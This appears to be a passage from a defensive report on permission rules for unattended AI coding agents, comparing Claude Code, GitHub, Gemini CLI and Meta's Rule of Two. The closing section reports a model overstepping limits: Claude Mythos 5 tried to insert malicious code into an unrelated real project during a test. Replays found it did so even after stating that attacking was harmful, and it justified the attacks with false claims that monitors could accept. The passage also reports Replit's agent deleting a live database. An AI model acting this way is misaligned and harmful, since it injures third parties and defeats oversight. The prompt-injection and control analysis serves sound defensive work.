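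Reading deserves more caution than the top row suggests. Reading and posting a public comment are both automatic actions, so an agent could read a secret and then reveal it in a comment. Podala Narasimha deals with this separately, by keeping secrets out of everything the agent's tools return.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which agents build and run large computations for scientists on shared research machines. The system has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only suggests changes. At "approve", the default, it edits files in the user's project folders freely but asks before writing anywhere else, since a file elsewhere might control the agent's permissions. It also asks before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for ordinary commands. At "autopilot", it would act without asking.

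Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any type of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that agents can perform it reliably without human correction, and they collect that evidence by recording what happens after each failed run. When they published, they had no user feedback to evaluate.

Basing an agent's autonomy on its track record seems right for guarding against honest mistakes. It protects less well against attackers, because an action that succeeded 500 times on colleagues' projects may still fail on the first hostile project. The record would have to come from the kind of material the agent will read when it runs unattended.

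### What the nightly review may do

The agent needs very little authority if the maintainers split the nightly review into separate jobs, as GitHub suggests. A headless run prints the agent's final text, which another program can pass on, so the agent doesn't even need permission to write a file.

| Action | At night | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the proposed code and test results | Allow | dontAsk mode, limited to the working folders |
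| Run the tests | Allow, in the separate job | A temporary machine without secrets |
| Install a package the job doesn't list | Refuse and record | dontAsk mode |
| Contact other sites | Refuse | Sandbox network limits |
| Post the review | Hold as a draft | The program that handles the agent's output |
| Push code, merge or approve | Refuse | No repository token in the agent's job |
| Make many refused calls | Stop and alert a maintainer | The program that started the run |

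The maintainers need to write a small program for the last row, because Claude Code doesn't end a headless run after repeated refusals. The program can count refusals as Claude Code reports them and stop the run at a limit the maintainers choose.

Holding the review as a draft delays the contributor by a few hours. Maintainers who find that too slow could have the review posted automatically, labeled as not read by a person. They would then accept the risk that a misled agent might publish something foolish, or private information it had access to.

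A job that repairs code needs more freedom, because the maintainers can't list every command in advance. Auto mode with --permission-prompts none fits that job better. The agent can work in a sandbox and leave its changes for a separate job to turn into a pull request. If the classifier misses a bad edit, a reviewer may still catch it before the code reaches the default branch.

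## Arguments for stricter, equal and looser rules in unattended runs

Once the maintainers split the work into separate jobs, the nightly review needs almost no authority. A developer who runs the same review at their desk usually gives the agent far more, and it isn't obvious that this difference makes sense. There are arguments for making the rules stricter when nobody is there, for keeping them the same in every run, for loosening the action rules if the run is isolated, and for mostly ignoring whether anyone is present.

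### Stricter rules when nobody is there

The argument for stricter rules has three premises:

1. In a supervised run, a person can refuse a harmful tool call or stop the agent.
2. In an unattended run, nobody can do either.
3. Nothing else in the unattended run makes up for the loss.

If all three are true, an unattended run under the same rules is less safe, so the harness should allow it less.

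GitHub takes roughly this view of its Agentic Workflows. It argues that agents without real-time supervision let teams do more work in their build pipelines, but that this "requires novel guardrails". GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes layers of protection for when an attacker already controls a container and can misuse all of the container's privileges.

Claude Code has a similar difference in plan mode, where the agent should research and propose a change without editing anything. If a user at a terminal has made the bypassPermissions mode available, Claude Code doesn't enforce the ban on edits, although the model still receives the instruction. Anthropic says Claude Code does enforce the ban in a headless run.

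The evidence on human approval weakens the first premise. Anthropic's paid testers let about 86 percent of dangerous commands through, so removing reviewers like them loses little protection. Stricter rules for everything would block useful work to replace a check that stopped few dangerous commands. The third premise also fails for some runs, because a classifier or a sandbox can replace part of what the person did.

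A defender of stricter rules can reply that people catch certain things, such as a public post nobody asked for, and that refusing a call usually does less damage than allowing a harmful one. Both points seem right, but they support a much narrower rule, under which an unattended agent could run tests as freely as a supervised one but couldn't publish, delete or spend anything unless someone had authorized it beforehand. Stricter rules than this can backfire, because maintainers whose job fails every night may switch the checks off.

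### The same rules in both modes

Google fixed the automatic trust in Gemini CLI by making headless mode follow the same rule as interactive mode. According to OSV, Google's stated aim was "consistency and user control".

The argument for equal rules is that people can miss differences between modes. Each difference is extra behaviour that developers have to write, document and test, but they use the interactive version every day and notice its faults sooner. Maintainers often try a job interactively before they schedule it, and they expect it to behave the same way unattended. Both groups can therefore miss a difference until an outsider finds it, as security researchers did with Gemini CLI. Equal rules also let a maintainer reproduce a failure from an unattended run in an interactive session.

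However, the rules can't be completely identical. A rule that requires the harness to ask someone can't work when nobody is there to ask, so developers have to substitute a different rule in unattended runs.

The best answer is to keep everything the same in unattended runs except the last step, as Claude Code does with its `--permission-prompts none` option. The permission rules, hooks and permission mode still decide each call first, and Claude Code "denies only the requests that nothing else resolves", in Anthropic's words. Developers can test one deliberate difference much more easily than a separate set of rules.

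Using the same rules for attended and unattended runs can still leave both with loose rules. The same rules can also protect less in an unattended run if they rely on a person. Auto mode, for example, falls back on the user after repeated blocks, so copying it unchanged into a nightly job removes that safeguard.

### Looser action rules on an isolated machine

The case for giving an unattended agent more freedom depends on what a tool call could damage. On a temporary machine with no useful credentials and no route to the internet, a bad call can only harm files that the next run will replace. A permission prompt there protects almost nothing, and at night it stalls the run because nobody will answer it. A developer's laptop holds much more, so it can make sense to let an agent do things on an isolated machine that it would need permission for on the laptop.

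Anthropic's advice to use bypassPermissions only in isolated environments follows this reasoning. Claude Code enforces a small part of this advice by refusing to start in that mode with root privileges on Linux and macOS, though Anthropic says it skips this check inside a sandbox it recognises. Claude Code's cloud sessions are one example of isolation. Each session on Anthropic's machines runs in its own virtual machine with limited network access. The user's GitHub credential stays outside the virtual machine, in a proxy that rejects any attempt to delete a branch. Anthropic reclaims the virtual machine after a period of inactivity.

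However, isolation tends to weaken over time. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. They attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. They also point out that users widen an agent's permissions each time they choose "always allow", and that nothing narrows them again. A build machine that initially holds nothing worth stealing may also acquire a deployment key within months.

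Maintainers can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program test the job's isolation before the agent starts. The program can try to reach a forbidden site, check for credentials that shouldn't be there, and stop the job if it finds a gap.

A sandbox protects the machine, but it doesn't protect people who later use what the agent produced. If a misled agent puts a harmful change in a patch, the patch is just as harmful outside the sandbox. Looser rules are therefore a better fit for the job that only runs the tests than for one that repairs code, unless someone reviews the repair as carefully as they would review a stranger's code.

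### Rules based on inputs and credentials

Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* proposes a rule that mostly doesn't depend on attendance, called the Agents Rule of Two. It concerns three properties that a session can have:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants a session to have no more than two of these three properties. If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

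The reasoning is that the worst prompt injections need hostile text, something valuable to reach and a way to act on it. Removing any one of these prevents the worst outcomes, and none of them changes when a person leaves the room. There are eight possible combinations of the three properties, and supervision matters in only one. Applied to the pull-request example and some variations, the rule gives these results:

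| Run | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive access | Can act outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on the developer's laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Nightly job that holds a repository token and posts its own review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Nightly agent that writes a draft and has no repository token | Yes | Little | No | Can run alone |
| Job on a private repository, reading only colleagues' work | No | Yes | Yes | Can run alone |
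| Tests on a temporary machine without secrets or network access | Yes | No | No | Can run alone |

The laptop and the first nightly job fall into the same category, although only the laptop has a person watching. The rule accepts human approval as a remedy for both, which is probably its weakest point because people often approve dangerous commands.

GitHub has built part of this approach into a product. Its integrity filter checks each issue, comment or pull request that an agent requests, using the author's relationship to the repository and whether anyone has merged the content. GitHub says a gateway removes anything below the maintainers' chosen integrity level before it reaches the model, and logs what it removed.

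One objection is that nobody will do the labelling. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 let users label data by how far they trust it, and they attribute this more to the mental effort of labelling than to the work. GitHub's filter avoids most of that effort because GitHub already records who wrote each item. But the labels are only as reliable as those records. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, everything in a private repository counts as approved. A customer's email would therefore pass the filter if a colleague pasted it into a private issue.

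A more serious objection is that many accidents involve no attacker. An agent on a private repository may read only colleagues' work and still delete the wrong thing. Because Meta's rule concerns prompt injection, it would let that agent run alone with powerful credentials. Narrower credentials help here too, but some jobs need broad ones. In those jobs, it matters whether someone is there to stop a mistake, so human presence should remain a secondary factor.

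### Can Claude Code's combination be defended?

Claude Code's headless mode is looser than its interactive mode on some inputs and stricter on actions. The best defence of this difference is that whoever sets up a job has already shown trust in the folder, but no one can foresee every tool call. A team that schedules a job on its own repository probably wants its own hooks to run, but probably doesn't want an agent to run commands nobody listed.

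The loosening is also only partial, so the same run counts as trusted for some purposes but not others. A project's rules for allowing tool calls still need a trust decision. But Anthropic says a headless session counts as having accepted the trust dialog when, for example, Claude Code decides whether to run Git to check if a settings file belongs to the repository.

The defence fails when a stranger can write to the folder, because hooks and MCP servers start without a tool call. Hooks can even approve calls that the harness would otherwise deny, so strict limits on tool calls depend on what configuration the folder is allowed to load. For strangers' code, it is easier to defend inheriting almost no configuration and giving the agent more freedom inside a sandbox. Claude Code's default can't suit both trusted folders and strangers' folders, and a mistake does much more harm in a stranger's.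 If a trusted repository's hooks stopped loading, its maintainers could name them in the job's definition. Bare mode is therefore the better default, and Anthropic plans to make it the default.

### Hard cases

Suppose the maintainers trust everything in their repository, but the nightly agent sorts new issues that anyone can write. Workspace trust doesn't help, because the folder is trustworthy and the danger is in the issue text. Using the same rules for headless and interactive runs doesn't help either, because a developer sorting the issues in an interactive session would face the same text. Integrity filtering can separate trusted content from untrusted content, and GitHub Next illustrates it with a daily job that labels issues from trusted contributors. But a public project mainly wants help with issues from strangers, and filtering those out leaves the agent with little to do.

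They would have to let the agent read the strangers' text and give up something else. For instance, the agent could return one label for each issue, and an ordinary program could apply the label only if it is on a fixed list. A hostile issue could then, at worst, get the wrong label.

A person who approves everything undermines any rule that depends on someone being present. The harness records the run as supervised, but every risky call goes ahead. The harness could look for suspiciously fast approvals, but a careful developer may also approve a familiar test command in a second. It is more useful to ask, before the run starts, whether the maintainers could accept the result if someone approved every prompt. If so, it matters little whether anyone is present; otherwise, the run needs fewer credentials or a separate reviewer for the few important decisions.

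Claude Code's warning about bypassPermissions shows how human presence can become a formality. The first time someone starts an interactive session with that mode enabled, Anthropic requires them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Claude Code saves the answer and doesn't show the warning again. The saved answer also covers later background sessions, so accepting once can take the place of supervision for months.

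A run can also lose its supervisor partway through, when a developer falls asleep or a connection drops. Equal rules handle this well because the harness doesn't have to detect the change. Stricter or looser rules need a safe default for when nobody answers, such as Claude Code's refusal to delete a critical folder after two minutes without a response. If the user has written a rule that requires a prompt for the command, Claude Code instead waits indefinitely, which is safe but may stall the work overnight.

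The larger danger in this case is that the run started as a supervised session on the developer's laptop, so it may still have access to passwords and keys that nobody would have given to a nightly job. A harness can tighten its action rules when prompts go unanswered, but it can't easily take those credentials back from programs that are already running. It would be safer to give supervised sessions narrow credentials from the start.

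Finally, an attacker may be able to choose which mode runs. A product then protects its users only as well as its weaker mode does. In Claude Code, an attacker who wants a project's configuration to load would prefer a headless run, while an attacker who wants the agent to act freely would prefer an interactive session in auto mode.

A project's own settings can influence which permission mode Claude Code uses. Claude Code ignores them if they select auto mode or bypassPermissions, but they can still select acceptEdits, which lets the agent edit and delete files in the working folder without asking. A mode that the maintainers set on the command line overrides the project's choice, so a scheduled job should always set one there.

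A stranger can also influence which job starts by opening an issue, writing a comment or proposing a change. GitHub's *Example* describes a check of the person's relationship to the repository before the agent starts. If the person doesn't qualify, GitHub skips the run, and their text never reaches a model.

A misled agent could even choose the mode itself by starting a second agent with fewer checks. Auto mode's classifier blocks this by default if the second agent would run without human approval or a sandbox. It also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface. But the classifier makes mistakes, so it would be better if changing modes didn't help an attacker. Equal rules achieve this, and rules based on authorship mostly do too, because changing modes doesn't change who wrote the text.

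### Does good conduct under supervision predict conduct alone?

Maintainers often watch an agent for a few weeks and then let it run by itself, assuming that an agent that behaves well while someone is watching will also behave well when no one is. Research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some reason to doubt this.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. The test had internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

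Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the notes summarising the model's earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the attack. When asked, it said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds once the notes included about four pieces of evidence. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including models from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

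The replays show that a model's answers to questions are poor evidence of what it will do in a long task. A maintainer who asks an agent whether it would ever publish a secret, and gets a sensible reply, has learned little about what it will do in the nightly run. The replays included no comparison of watched and unwatched runs, so they can't show that a model behaves worse because nobody is there.

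Good conduct in tests is also hard to interpret. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent or less. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. If suspicion explains part of it, a record from closely watched runs could make an agent look safer than it is when no one is watching. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the rates may be very different for ordinary code reviews.

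The replays also point to a difficulty with Meta's suggestion that some other reliable check could replace a person. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its target was part of the simulation. A monitor that reads these arguments may accept them, and Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason. Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't see the agent's explanations.

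A few weeks of supervised runs can still reveal missing packages, badly worded instructions and other ordinary faults, but they are weaker grounds for giving the agent more authority when it works alone. AISI responded to the incident by strengthening its test environments so that they prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Maintainers can apply the same standard to the nightly review by giving the agent only the credentials they would trust it with even if it behaved worse alone than under supervision.
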